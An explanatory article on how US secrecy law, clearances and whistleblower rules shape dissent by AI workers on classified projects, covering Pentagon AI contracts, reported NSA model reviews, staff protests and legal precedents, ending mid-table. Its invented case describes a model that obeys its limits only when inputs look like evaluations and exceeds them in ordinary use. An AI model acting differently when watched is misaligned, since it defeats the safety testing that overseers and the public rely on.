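# Whistleblowing and internal dissent about AI risk under security clearances

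## What changes when a worker's safety concern about AI is classified?

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) in defense and intelligence work, and some of the people who build and test these systems do so under official secrecy. They hold security clearances, meaning that a government has decided they may receive classified information up to a stated level. Classified information is information that a government has formally marked as harmful to national security if disclosed. Some cleared staff are civil servants or soldiers, and others work for companies under contract to an agency.

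Workers with security clearances sometimes conclude that a system is unsafe or that their employer is ignoring a risk. An engineer at an ordinary software company who reaches that conclusion may lose her job for talking about it, but she rarely risks prison. For cleared workers, the description of the fault may itself be classified. Under US law, the same description can then be a lawful report if given to an inspector general (a watchdog official inside an agency) and a crime if given to a newspaper. No large state-run project to build general AI is publicly known, so anyone who asks how the law would treat a warning from inside one has to reason from rules that officials and legislators wrote for other secrets.

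### Clearances, levels and compartments

A security clearance makes a person eligible to see classified information but doesn't by itself give her access to any. The Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023) explains that people can't apply for a clearance on their own. An agency must sponsor the person for work that requires access, and it decides whether to grant the clearance after investigators check her background. Employees of private contractors go through the same process. About 4.2 million people held clearances in October 2019, according to the latest public count the Service could find. Contractors and some people whose employment category was not identified together made up about a third of the total and nearly half of those with the highest clearance.

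President Barack Obama's executive order *Classified National Security Information* (2009), published by the Information Security Oversight Office, sets the classification levels by the harm that officials could reasonably expect from disclosure: "damage" to national security for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. The official who classifies something must be able to identify or describe that damage. If there is significant doubt about the level, the lower one applies.

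Besides eligibility, the order requires a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know". The last condition matters most day to day. It means that someone in the executive branch has determined that the recipient needs the information to carry out a lawful government function. Neither expertise nor a Top Secret clearance is enough. A researcher who wants a second opinion on a worrying test result therefore cannot take it to the best-qualified colleague if that colleague has no part in the project. A colleague who is a foreign citizen will usually be ineligible altogether, since agencies make only limited exceptions for people with special expertise. Members of Congress need no clearance, though their aides do, and even members must need the information for their work. The order permits disclosure to ineligible people in an emergency, to meet an imminent threat to life or to defend the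 homeland, but a worker who sees such a threat must leave the decision to the head of the agency or a designee.

Some secret work is divided into compartments that only named people can enter, even among those with the right clearance. Sensitive Compartmented Information covers intelligence sources and methods. Special access programs cover particular projects, and ordinarily only a few senior officials, such as the Secretary of Defense, can create one. Under the order, they must keep the number of people with access "reasonably small". For the most sensitive programs, an agency head may give access to the director of the office that oversees the classification system but to none of the director's staff. These limits matter when a worker raises a technical safety concern, because few people inside the compartment may be able to assess it. A compartment of forty people might contain two who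 know how to judge an AI model's test results, and both might report to the manager whose decision they doubt.

An agency can also withdraw a clearance, and the courts generally do not review its decision. A clearance may go inactive when its holder moves to a job that does not require one, according to *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026), a guide that researchers at the think tank RAND wrote for the government.

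### Why outsiders depend on insiders

In commercial AI, a worried employee is one source of information among several. Rival researchers can test a released chatbot and publish its faults, customers can complain or leave, reporters can talk to staff, and people who believe a product harmed them can sue and demand the company's documents. Secrecy weakens all of these checks. Outsiders can't test a model that runs only on a classified network, the customer is the agency that chose the model, reporters have no lawful way to get the test results, and people who have never heard of the system can't sue over it. Assessments of commercial models can be secret too. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2026, tells officials to set up a classified process for assessing what AI models can do in cyberattack and defense, and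 to share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Elected overseers are not much better placed than the public. The political theorist Rahul Sagar, whose book on secrecy and leaks the Claremont Review of Books discusses, sees little reason to expect lawmakers to take the lead in uncovering what a president has decided to conceal. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *What We Owe Whistleblowers* recounts how insiders' unauthorized disclosures about interrogation, detention, surveillance and killings prompted inquiries by congressional committees, inspectors general and the military. The Institute argues the leakers' side and can count only the episodes that surfaced, but in those episodes the official watchdogs acted after an insider had talked.

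### An invented case

In this invented case, an alignment researcher, who studies whether AI systems do what their makers intend, works for an AI company. She holds a security clearance and works on a contract with a defense agency, inside a compartment that most of the company's safety staff cannot enter. Her tests suggest that the model stays within the limits its operators have set when its inputs look like an evaluation, but sometimes exceeds those limits when the inputs look like ordinary use.

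This weakens the evidence that the model is safe, because that evidence comes from runs that look like evaluations, but it does not prove that the model is dangerous. At worst, the model could, once in service, act against its operators' wishes in ways they could not correct or stop, which AI researchers call loss of control. The difference may also be an artifact of how she built her tests. Her managers and the agency's officials read her write-up of the results and decide to deploy the model anyway.

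The worker could object internally, go to an inspector general or Congress, resign, or tell a journalist, or do several of these in turn. Which whistleblower rules cover her depends partly on whether the agency belongs to the intelligence community, the 18 government organizations that US law lists as intelligence bodies.

### Dissent, whistleblowing, leaks and resignation

Internal dissent means objecting to a decision within the organization that made it, whether or not anyone broke a rule. The researcher might write a memo to her manager or refuse to sign the test report. Only people with the clearance and the need to know will hear her objection. Many of them will have made the decision themselves, but they can also reverse it most quickly, and no secret leaves the compartment. The Foreign Service Journal (2022) describes American diplomats who disagreed with their own department's line.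 They wrote accurate press guidance every day, and found it altered by the time it reached the spokesman. One of them, a mid-level officer named Walker, came to see his choice as "Suck it up and go along, or resign."

Whistleblowing is reporting wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organization, but officials and scholars draw its boundary in nearly opposite places. *What Is Whistleblowing?*, a page from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which leads the intelligence community, defines whistleblowing as lawful. It means getting "the right information to the right people", which excludes people without a clearance or outside government. Edward Snowden, the contractor who gave journalists files on the National Security Agency's surveillance programs, was therefore not a whistleblower by this definition. *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*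 (Delmas, 2015) uses "government whistleblowing" to mean the unauthorized acquisition and disclosure of classified information, which makes it illegal by definition. Delmas also describes an earlier analysis by Peter Jubb, who required that the information go to an external recipient and enter the public domain. A researcher who sends a classified complaint to her agency's inspector general would not meet Jubb's requirements.

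The broad sense covers both of them, but their legal position depends on whether they have made a protected disclosure, which is a report that meets a whistleblower law's tests of content and recipient, so that reprisal for it is unlawful. If the researcher goes to an inspector general or a congressional committee, her concern reaches people outside her chain of command who can investigate or, in the case of Congress, cut off the money. The public hears of it only if those officials choose to speak and the secrecy rules let them.

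A leak is the disclosure of secret information to a person not authorized to receive it, whatever the motive. Pozen (2013), in *The Leaky Leviathan*, finds no settled definition among scholars or journalists. He uses a narrow one, a government insider's targeted disclosure of confidential information to a member of the media, outside any formal process and with an expectation of anonymity. That excludes signed memoirs and spying. The executive order's category of "unauthorized disclosure" is much wider. It covers any transfer of classified information to an unauthorized recipient, whether a reporter, a foreign agent or the researcher's husband. If she tells a journalist who publishes the information, it becomes available to everyone, including foreign governments, and she no longer controls which details they learn.

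Leaking and whistleblowing overlap but are not the same, as the philosopher Michael Walzer argues in *Just and Unjust Leaks*, reprinted in Majalla. An official who gives a reporter a secret to embarrass a rival is leaking but not whistleblowing. Some people protest internally before they go to the press. Peter Buxtun, of the US Public Health Service, filed two official protests about the Tuskegee syphilis experiment, in which government doctors left Black men untreated. As Delmas recounts, he then gave the story to the *Washington Star*, and nobody sued him for it. Buxtun's information was not classified, so a researcher with a security clearance can take only limited comfort from his example.

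Resignation conveys the least information. The employer learns that she objects strongly enough to leave. If she announces it, the public learns that a researcher has left a defense project, and perhaps that she is worried, but her nondisclosure agreement still bars her from giving the classified reasons. Her need to know ends with the job, so she will not find out whether the company later fixed the fault, and the compartment may have lost the only person who was looking for it.

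### A broken rule, a danger, a disagreement

What the worker reports matters as much as whom she tells. Suppose the contract incorporates a federal regulation requiring the company to report failed safety tests, and a manager recorded her failed test as a pass. A broken rule is the easiest kind of complaint for an investigator to handle, because he can compare the conduct with the rule's text. *Whistleblower Protections for Employees With Security Clearances*, a page on the federal inspectors general's website, includes violations of "law, rule, or regulation" among the wrongs that staff may report. For employees of contractors, the violation must relate to a federal contract or grant.

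The researcher may think that the system will hurt people even if everyone followed the rules and no rule covers models that behave one way in tests and another way in use. The same page lists "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" separately, so in principle a danger can qualify even if nobody has broken a rule. But the danger must be both substantial and specific. A report that a model steering armed drones ignored a stop command in trials is easier to present as a specific danger than a general fear that AI systems will one day escape control.

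The managers may also know everything she knows. They may have read her report, added some monitoring, and decided that the model's military value justifies the remaining danger. She then disagrees with their judgment of acceptable risk, and the official definitions are much less likely to cover that disagreement. ODNI excludes "policy disputes" and "management disagreements" from whistleblowing. An "urgent concern" is a serious intelligence complaint that US law requires officials to pass to Congress. *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* (DeVine, 2024) notes that its statutory definition also excludes "a difference of opinion concerning public policy matters".

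There is a decent reason for the exclusion. Agencies make risky decisions every day, and an inspector general who reopened each one at the request of whoever lost the argument would end up running the agency. But with AI, it can be very hard to tell a danger from a disagreement. A researcher who puts the chance of losing control of the model at one in fifty believes she is reporting a danger. Her manager, looking at the same test results, may put it at one in ten thousand and see a difference of opinion. The more carefully the managers have considered her evidence, the more her complaint looks like the kind the definitions exclude, even if she is right about the odds. The invented researcher is in roughly this position, since nobody hid her results and, as far as she knows, nobody broke a rule.

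## How much frontier AI work is already under government secrecy, and how have staff responded?

At least one AI company has promised to employ people in roughly the invented researcher's position. OpenAI announced in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (February 28, 2026) that the Pentagon would use its models on classified systems, with "cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop". By May the Pentagon had agreements of this kind with eight companies. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects government networks, has taken a central part in testing commercial models. Private companies still do most of the known work on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, and they do it to sell products to the public. Government secrecy so far covers military uses of those models and some official testing, and it may soon cover one field of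 research.

### Company models on classified networks

Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) lists the companies that the Pentagon announced on May 1: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX (which owns the AI developer xAI), Reflection and, a few hours later, Oracle. The contracts are mostly unpublished. In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren, who sits on the committee that oversees the Pentagon, wrote to the defense secretary that the department had given Congress and the public no details of the contracts except that they allow all "lawful operational use" on classified systems (Warren, 2026). She asked for the full text of each contract and whether all eight companies had accepted the same terms. Warren is a critic of the department, but her request suggests that she had not been given the contracts despite sitting on that committee.

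Contract excerpts published by OpenAI let the department use the system "for all lawful purposes", within what the company calls three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI says it can enforce these because the models run only in the cloud and it controls the safety filters around them. It could also end the contract if the government broke it. On March 2, after heavy criticism, the company announced an amendment that bars the department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial brokers. OpenAI also said the department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement, but the contract language OpenAI quoted does not include that assurance. The assurance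 matters to staff because the NSA belongs to the intelligence community, which has its own whistleblower rules.

Critics doubt that the red lines hold. The weapons clause applies only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Warren points out that no law forbids the department to use lethal autonomous weapons, and the department's own directive requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that officials interpret for themselves. OpenAI answers that such weapons would need a model running on the device, which a cloud service can't provide. It also says that the contract fixes the relevant laws and policies as they stood at signing, but the published excerpts specify a dated version only for the weapons directive. The surveillance clause depends on the words "intentionally" and "deliberately", and Warren asked the department whether the contracts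 permit surveillance of Americans that is incidental to some other purpose. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, told Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that he thought OpenAI had obtained some guarantee against certain kinds of mass surveillance, but that unpublished parts of the contract might undermine it.

Much therefore depends on the promise of cleared researchers, because if a red line is loosely worded, someone has to notice when the government crosses it, and only people with access to the classified system can. OpenAI has published no terms specifying what such a researcher could then tell the public. The excerpts also don't define "in the loop", which could mean anything from having the power to stop a deployment to being on a mailing list.

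Without a special contract term, the ordinary secrecy rules apply. The researcher could repeat the published clauses and say what she thinks of them, but she could not describe a classified request that she believes broke one. OpenAI could cancel the contract based on her evidence if she found an executive with the clearance and the need to know. The public might then learn that the company had withdrawn, but not the reason.

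Google's agreement seems to give its staff less to rely on. The company signed it on April 27, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026), by amending an existing Pentagon contract. The Pentagon gets access through an API, which lets a customer send requests to a model, and The Next Web reports that it may use the Gemini models for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement also says the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Nolan that this wording imposes no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. On Bullock's reading, Google must also remove technical safeguards that block a lawful use. If he is right, a cleared Google researcher could persuade the company to tighten a filter, and the government could then have it loosened.

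Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* reports that a Google spokesperson told Reuters the company believes nobody should use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Google had dropped out of a $100 million drone-swarm contest in February after an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web.

Anthropic is absent from the Pentagon's list because it refused to let the military use its Claude models without limits on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld that designation in September 2026, though a California court had found a parallel one unconstitutional, according to a November summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

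Even so, the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model by April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Anthropic had withheld the model from general release because of its hacking abilities. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) cites New York Times reporting that by August the agency was using Mythos to test the defenses of US military networks and was assessing how well the model could find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

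### Secret review of unreleased models

The White House order of June 2026, which set up the classified assessments of AI models' hacking abilities, has the NSA director decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order says that nothing in it authorizes mandatory licensing. In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models". According to Defense One, he did not name the companies involved or say whether any had handed over an unreleased system.

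On December 6, Axios described a less voluntary arrangement. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the NSA scrutinizes unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compares this to a secret regulatory regime. He does not name the models or the officials, or explain how the administration can reject a model under an order that rules out licensing. It may use informal pressure. A company that wants government contracts and has seen how the Pentagon treated Anthropic might well withdraw a model after a call from an official.

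Secret review can put even staff who never work on military contracts in an odd position. In the opinion piece *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) warns that developers without clearances may not learn how their own models scored. She offers this as a possibility, but it follows naturally from a classified test. It would considerably affect a safety team, because two colleagues might share responsibility for a model when only one of them is allowed to know that the government found a danger in it. Hickok also acknowledges a case for secrecy, since a public benchmark would show adversaries which attacks the government can and can't detect.

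Before the order, outsiders could read some official test results in reports from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian unit of the Commerce Department that tests models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials had told the center to pause its public reports while agencies implemented the order. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican who supports the NSA's role, responded by asking the White House to let the center go on publishing "to the extent possible".

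Some publication continued. The website of NIST, the standards institute that houses the center, has later entries on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which their developer released in June and August. Anyone could already download both, so the entries are weak evidence of whether the public would hear of a fault in an unreleased American model.

### The cryptography pause

The government's reported limits on cryptography research go further, because they concern what companies may study. Encryption protects payments, private messages and state secrets with mathematical problems that outsiders can't solve in any practical time. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break it. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing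 power. The administration asked them to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

VandeHei could not establish whether every company complied. Reuters, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported on the same day that all three had. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, relays that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and that Google had almost stopped its work in November. Reuters also reported that the NSA has drafted rules and shown them to the companies. The drafts would require government clearances for people doing sensitive AI cryptography work, give the agency a first look at any significant code-breaking result, and limit how far commercial users could probe encryption for flaws. Reuters could not determine whether the drafts would become formal rules or who would enforce them.

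The NSA replied on December 8 that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026). It said it was working with the companies to defend them against foreign intelligence services, which it said "are actively targeting their models, research, and people" (Lotz, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*, 2026). The agency did not say whether it had asked anyone to pause or narrow cryptography research (DiMolfetta, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, 2026). The evidence for the pause comes from anonymous sources but is fairly good, because separate news organizations reported it and the NSA did not deny it when it had an obvious chance to. The evidence for the clearance rule is weaker, and the rule is only a proposal.

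If the NSA adopted the rule, it would extend secrecy to a new kind of worker. The OpenAI researchers on the Pentagon contract get clearances because they handle the government's information. By contrast, a mathematician who studies encryption at an AI lab uses her employer's computers to work on problems that anyone may think about. Her employment contract may stop her from publishing, but the penalty for breaking it is ordinarily a lawsuit or dismissal. Under the proposal, she would need the government's permission to do the work and would have to show the NSA her findings first. Reuters noted that the government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. It is also unclear whether the government has the legal power to do so with privately funded research.

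The case for secrecy is also unusually strong here. A thief can use a working method for breaking encryption as soon as he reads it, which is not true of a finding that a model behaves differently under test. Officials also allowed some public disclosure. On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that their researchers had independently discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the discoveries posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. VandeHei, who reports that the White House circulated the statement, regards the episode as good governance. But the companies and the government agreed on this warning, so it doesn't show what would happen if a researcher thought the agreed version was too mild.

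### A task force, and a proposal for a state project

On October 4, 2026, President Donald Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new body called the Super Intelligence Force, which the Associated Press describes as a government task force on AI (*Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, Newsday, 2026). Its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Trump said it would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, infrastructure providers and AI companies (*Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, Fortune, 2026).

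The choice of Clayton to lead the Force is more revealing than its name. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, notes that he will now steer broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, which is unusual work for an intelligence chief. VandeHei, a reporter, thinks the NSA's hidden role in AI safety "almost certainly" helped Clayton get the job, since he oversees the agency. That is an inference, but a plausible one. The Force, as Trump announced it, is a group of senior officials who coordinate policy and consult outsiders, not a laboratory.

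A government program to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks) remains a proposal. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to advise it on China, recommended that lawmakers establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach that goal. The commission's recommendations do not bind Congress. It suggested long-term government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data center companies, so the program would probably draw on the same firms that now serve the Pentagon's classified networks.

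### Protest before the secrets arrived

Staff at AI companies have objected to secret government work several times, almost always while a contract was being negotiated or just after it was signed. At that point most of them knew nothing classified and could speak without breaking secrecy law.

The model for these protests is the 2018 revolt by Google employees over Project Maven. Google was helping the Pentagon use AI to analyze drone surveillance footage, as part of the military's process for choosing targets. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel the project and promise never to build warfare technology, and around a dozen resigned, according to press reports at the time. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. It then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance violating international norms. The Pentagon continued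 Maven with other contractors.

A smaller refusal the same year bears more directly on secrecy. Bloomberg reported in June 2018 that a group of engineers in Google's cloud division had declined to build an "air gap", a feature that physically separates a customer's computers from other networks. Google needed it to compete for sensitive military contracts, but postponed it after the engineers, known to colleagues as the Group of Nine, refused. They delayed a feature needed for secret contracts without having any classified information or leaking anything.

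In February 2026, as the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its limits, employees of its competitors took Anthropic's side. More than 100 people who worked on AI at Google wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for similar limits. An open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided" urged the leaders of Google and OpenAI to jointly refuse to permit domestic mass surveillance and killing without human oversight. On February 27, TechCrunch counted more than 300 signatures from Google and more than 60 from OpenAI. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement the next day.

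Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics and hardware at OpenAI, resigned in early March. She said publicly that AI has a role in national security, but that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization deserved more deliberation than they got. She could describe both the risk and the company's haste because neither was secret. OpenAI also faced customer boycotts. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "sloppy and opportunistic", apologized and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. Nolan's account does not separate the influence of staff from that of customers, and probably nobody outside the company could.

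The Google letter of April 2026 asked for more than the February letters had. Some 600 employees urged chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified work because misuse could occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". If Google only banned certain uses, then on a classified network most employees could not find out whether the government obeyed the ban. They would have to trust the government, or a few cleared colleagues who could not tell them what they knew. Google signed its agreement on the day the letter became public.

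| Protest | People | Demand | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven letter, Google, 2018 | About 4,000 signatures, around a dozen resignations | Cancel the project, never build warfare technology | Google let the contract lapse and published limits on military AI |
| "Air gap" refusal, Google, 2018 | About nine engineers | None made publicly; they declined the work | Google postponed the feature |
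| Letters backing Anthropic, February 2026 | More than 100 at Google on one letter; more than 360 at Google and OpenAI on the other | Keep limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons | OpenAI signed within a day or so, Google two months later |
| Kalinowski's resignation, OpenAI, March 2026 | One senior manager | More deliberation before such a deal | The agreement stood, with the amendment OpenAI had already announced |
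| Letter to Pichai, Google, April 2026 | About 600 signatures, later around 1,000 | Refuse all classified work | Google went ahead |

### Why staff had less leverage in 2026

The later letters drew fewer people from a much larger company. Alphabet, Google's parent, had about 85,000 employees in early 2018 and more than 180,000 by 2026. Nearly one employee in twenty signed the Maven letter, compared with about one in two hundred for the April letter, even using the count of 1,000 signatures that a Google DeepMind researcher later reported to Nolan. Some staff may have been afraid to sign. The same researcher said others never heard of the letter because Google did not tell employees clearly that it was negotiating with the Pentagon or had signed an agreement. The drop therefore doesn't prove that staff had become more comfortable with military work.

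Laura Nolan (a namesake of the reporter), a former employee who resigned over Maven, blames the job market and the company's internal controls. She told Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting have made workers easier to replace, and that managers hope AI will replace more of them. After Maven, Google shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for employees to find each other. Losing engineers was expensive for Google in 2018, but by 2026 the company planned to employ fewer of them, so a threat to quit carried less weight. This explanation rests on the accounts of a few people who opposed the deals, but it fits the order of events.

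Competitors and the government also changed the consequences of refusing. When Google dropped Maven in 2018, it risked only one contract and some criticism. In 2026, it could argue that a refusal would achieve little because OpenAI and xAI had already accepted broad terms, and it could point to Anthropic as a warning of what it might lose by refusing. Employees can make a contract embarrassing for their managers, but that pressure can't easily outweigh a threat to the rest of the company's business. In February 2025, Google had also removed from its principles the pledge on weapons and surveillance that it published after Maven, so protesters could no longer accuse it of breaking that promise.

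The product matters at least as much, although the protesters rarely mention it. Maven was a separate project, and the air gap was a feature that specific engineers had to write. They could refuse because the work was a defined task with a deadline. In 2026 the Pentagon bought access to a general model that Google was already building for other customers. A researcher who improves Gemini's reasoning improves it for both students and military planners, and she has no separate military task to refuse. The anonymous DeepMind researcher made a similar point. He had believed his work would do good, but the government might now use it "in very different ways". To avoid working for the classified customer, he would have to stop working on the model altogether.

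Some staff can still refuse specific work, because classified deployments need cleared engineers and, at OpenAI, cleared safety researchers. A researcher who thinks the contract is wrong can decline such a role, as the Group of Nine declined to build the air gap, and remain free to criticize the contract publicly. But if all the strongest critics decline, the company will fill the posts with people who have fewer objections, and they will be the only staff able to see what the model does.

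## What can the government make secret, and what does a clearance holder promise?

A researcher who turns down a cleared post can keep criticizing her company's military contracts because US classification rules cover only certain information. Presidents wrote most of those rules. President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the three classification levels and determines what officials may and may not put in them. It still appears to be in force, since Lauren Harper linked to it as the governing text in September 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*. She complained that executive orders control the system almost exclusively, with nuclear weapons information as the main exception.

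### The power to classify

An official can classify information for the first time only if four conditions hold. The official must have written authority to do so. The information must be owned, controlled or produced by the government, or produced for it. It must fall into at least one of eight subject categories. The official must also expect that disclosing it would damage national security in a way they can describe.

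The subject categories cover almost all AI work. They include weapons systems, cryptology, "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security", and the "vulnerabilities or capabilities" of systems related to national security. The hypothetical researcher's finding counts as a vulnerability because an adversary who knew which inputs make the model exceed its limits might try to use them.

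Most cleared staff never make an original decision of this kind. An agency writes a guide listing which facts about a program are secret, and everyone on the program marks new documents to match. Harper cites the last usable government-wide figures, from 2017, when agencies reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million copied ones. The researcher would therefore probably mark her own test report secret, following a guide written by people who may never have thought about this type of fault.

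The order also forbids officials to classify information in order to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, prevent embarrassment, restrain competition, or delay the release of something that needs no protection. These bans depend on the official's motive, which an outsider can rarely determine. A manager who marks a report on a failed test Secret because the failure would embarrass him breaks the rule. He probably doesn't break it if his reason is that the report contains inputs that would help an enemy, even though classifying it also spares him embarrassment.

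Basic research has a separate exemption, but it covers only work "not clearly related to the national security". It would probably cover a general finding that language models behave differently when tested, but probably not the same measurement on a model that helps choose military targets. The executive branch alone decides what is "clearly related", so the exemption shrinks as officials come to see more of AI as a security matter.

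Under the order, people with authorized access to information are "encouraged and expected" to challenge a marking they think is wrong. Agencies must protect them from retribution and arrange a review by an impartial official or panel. The challenger can then appeal to a panel of senior officials from several agencies, though an agency head who loses there can appeal to the president. The information stays classified in the meantime, and the order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. A successful challenge could free the researcher to publish her finding, but the panel would decide only whether the finding needed to be secret, not whether the model was safe.

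### Nuclear secrets and the *Progressive* case

Congress set a different rule for nuclear weapons information. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of the special nuclear material that fuels them, or the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has removed the data from the category. The definition does not depend on who produced the data. On the government's reading, a physicist who worked out a bomb design at home could not lawfully publish it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is secret even if no official has marked it.

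The government tested that reading in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer without a clearance, had used public documents, interviews and visits to weapons plants to piece together how a hydrogen bomb works. *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish his article to show how much needless secrecy surrounded nuclear policy. The Department of Energy saw a draft, said it contained Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The editors refused, and the government asked a federal court to block publication.

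Judge Robert Warren granted the injunction in March. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but found that it might help a country build a hydrogen bomb sooner, and he considered that risk worse than delaying publication. The magazine's experts answered that anyone could assemble the same ideas from the open literature. During the case, a researcher found reports with sensitive weapons details on the public shelves of the library at Los Alamos, a government weapons laboratory.

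The magazine appealed. In September, before the appeals court ruled, a Madison newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a California programmer who had worked out much of the same material. The government then dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. As a result, no appeals court has decided whether the Constitution lets the government suppress a nuclear idea that a private citizen developed without access to secrets. Warren's ruling shows that a judge may stop a publication when the feared harm is catastrophic and a statute covers the information, but no such statute exists for AI.

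### Patents and cryptography papers

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also lets the government silence people who never worked for it. The patent office shows sensitive applications to defense agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret, even if the government paid for none of the work. The order lasts up to a year, and the agency can renew it. The inventor can seek compensation for her losses, but if she defies the order, she can lose her claim to the patent and face prosecution. In recent years, roughly 6,000 orders have been in force, according to figures the Federation of American Scientists obtained, though many covered government-funded inventions.

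Two secrecy orders from 1978 resemble today's dispute over AI and encryption. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device. Carl Nicolai and his partners, working privately in Seattle, invented a voice scrambler for radios. The patent office imposed secrecy on both inventions at the National Security Agency's request, and the agency withdrew its requests after Davida and Nicolai protested publicly. They could protest because the orders covered the technical details of the inventions and not their opinions of the agency.

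Inventors can avoid the Act by not applying for a patent. Academic cryptographers mostly wanted to publish papers, and the NSA had no clear power to stop them. In 1977, an NSA employee warned a professional society of engineers that presenting cryptography papers at international meetings might break arms export rules. The warning angered researchers, and the NSA's director, Bobby Inman, looked for a compromise. In 1981, a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that authors voluntarily send papers to the agency before publication. The agency could ask for changes, and an advisory committee would consider disagreements, but the author could publish anyway. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

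Some researchers took part, and the arrangement faded during the 1980s. Because it depended on goodwill, one unwilling person could defeat a request for silence. In 1989, the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on encryption by Ralph Merkle, a Xerox researcher, but the programmer John Gilmore obtained a copy and posted it on the internet. The draft rules that the NSA has reportedly shown AI companies in 2026 would rely instead on clearances, which come with signed promises and penalties.

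### Which AI information could the government reach?

No court seems to have ruled on how these powers apply to a commercial AI model, so the answers below come from the wording of the rules. Under the executive order, the main obstacle to classifying such a model is the ownership condition. A company that trains a model with its own money, on its own computers, for ordinary customers has not produced it for the government, so officials can't classify the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behavior) merely because a foreign power would like to have them.

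Selling the model to the Pentagon complicates this only a little. A copy on a classified network is arguably "under the control" of the government, but the order does not define control. The White House defined it in a predecessor order from 1995 as an agency's authority to regulate access to information it originated. An agency that licenses a company's standard model did not originate the weights, and it can't regulate access to the copies that the company runs for everyone else. But if the agency pays for a special version, the company has produced that version for the government. The weights might also reveal secrets if engineers train the special version on classified documents, because models can memorize parts of their training data.

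Similarly, an agency can classify a training method that it paid a contractor to develop, but not one that a company developed for its commercial products. If the company seeks a patent, the Invention Secrecy Act could apply even without a government contract. AI companies tend to keep their most valuable methods as trade secrets, which protects the methods from competitors and keeps them outside the Act.

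Whether the government can classify a safety test result depends on who ran the test and for whom. When the NSA assesses a company's unreleased model, it can classify the result because it produced it. If the company's own staff find the same weakness independently, their result belongs to the company, and they might not know that a secret version exists. A colleague with a clearance who has read the government's assessment is in a harder position, since a public comment from her might confirm something she learned in secret. The hypothetical researcher ran her tests under a defense contract, so the government can clearly classify her results. Officials may also classify a collection of individually harmless results if the collection reveals something that the separate results do not.

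| Material | The government's reach without a contract or new law | What would extend it |
|---|---|---|
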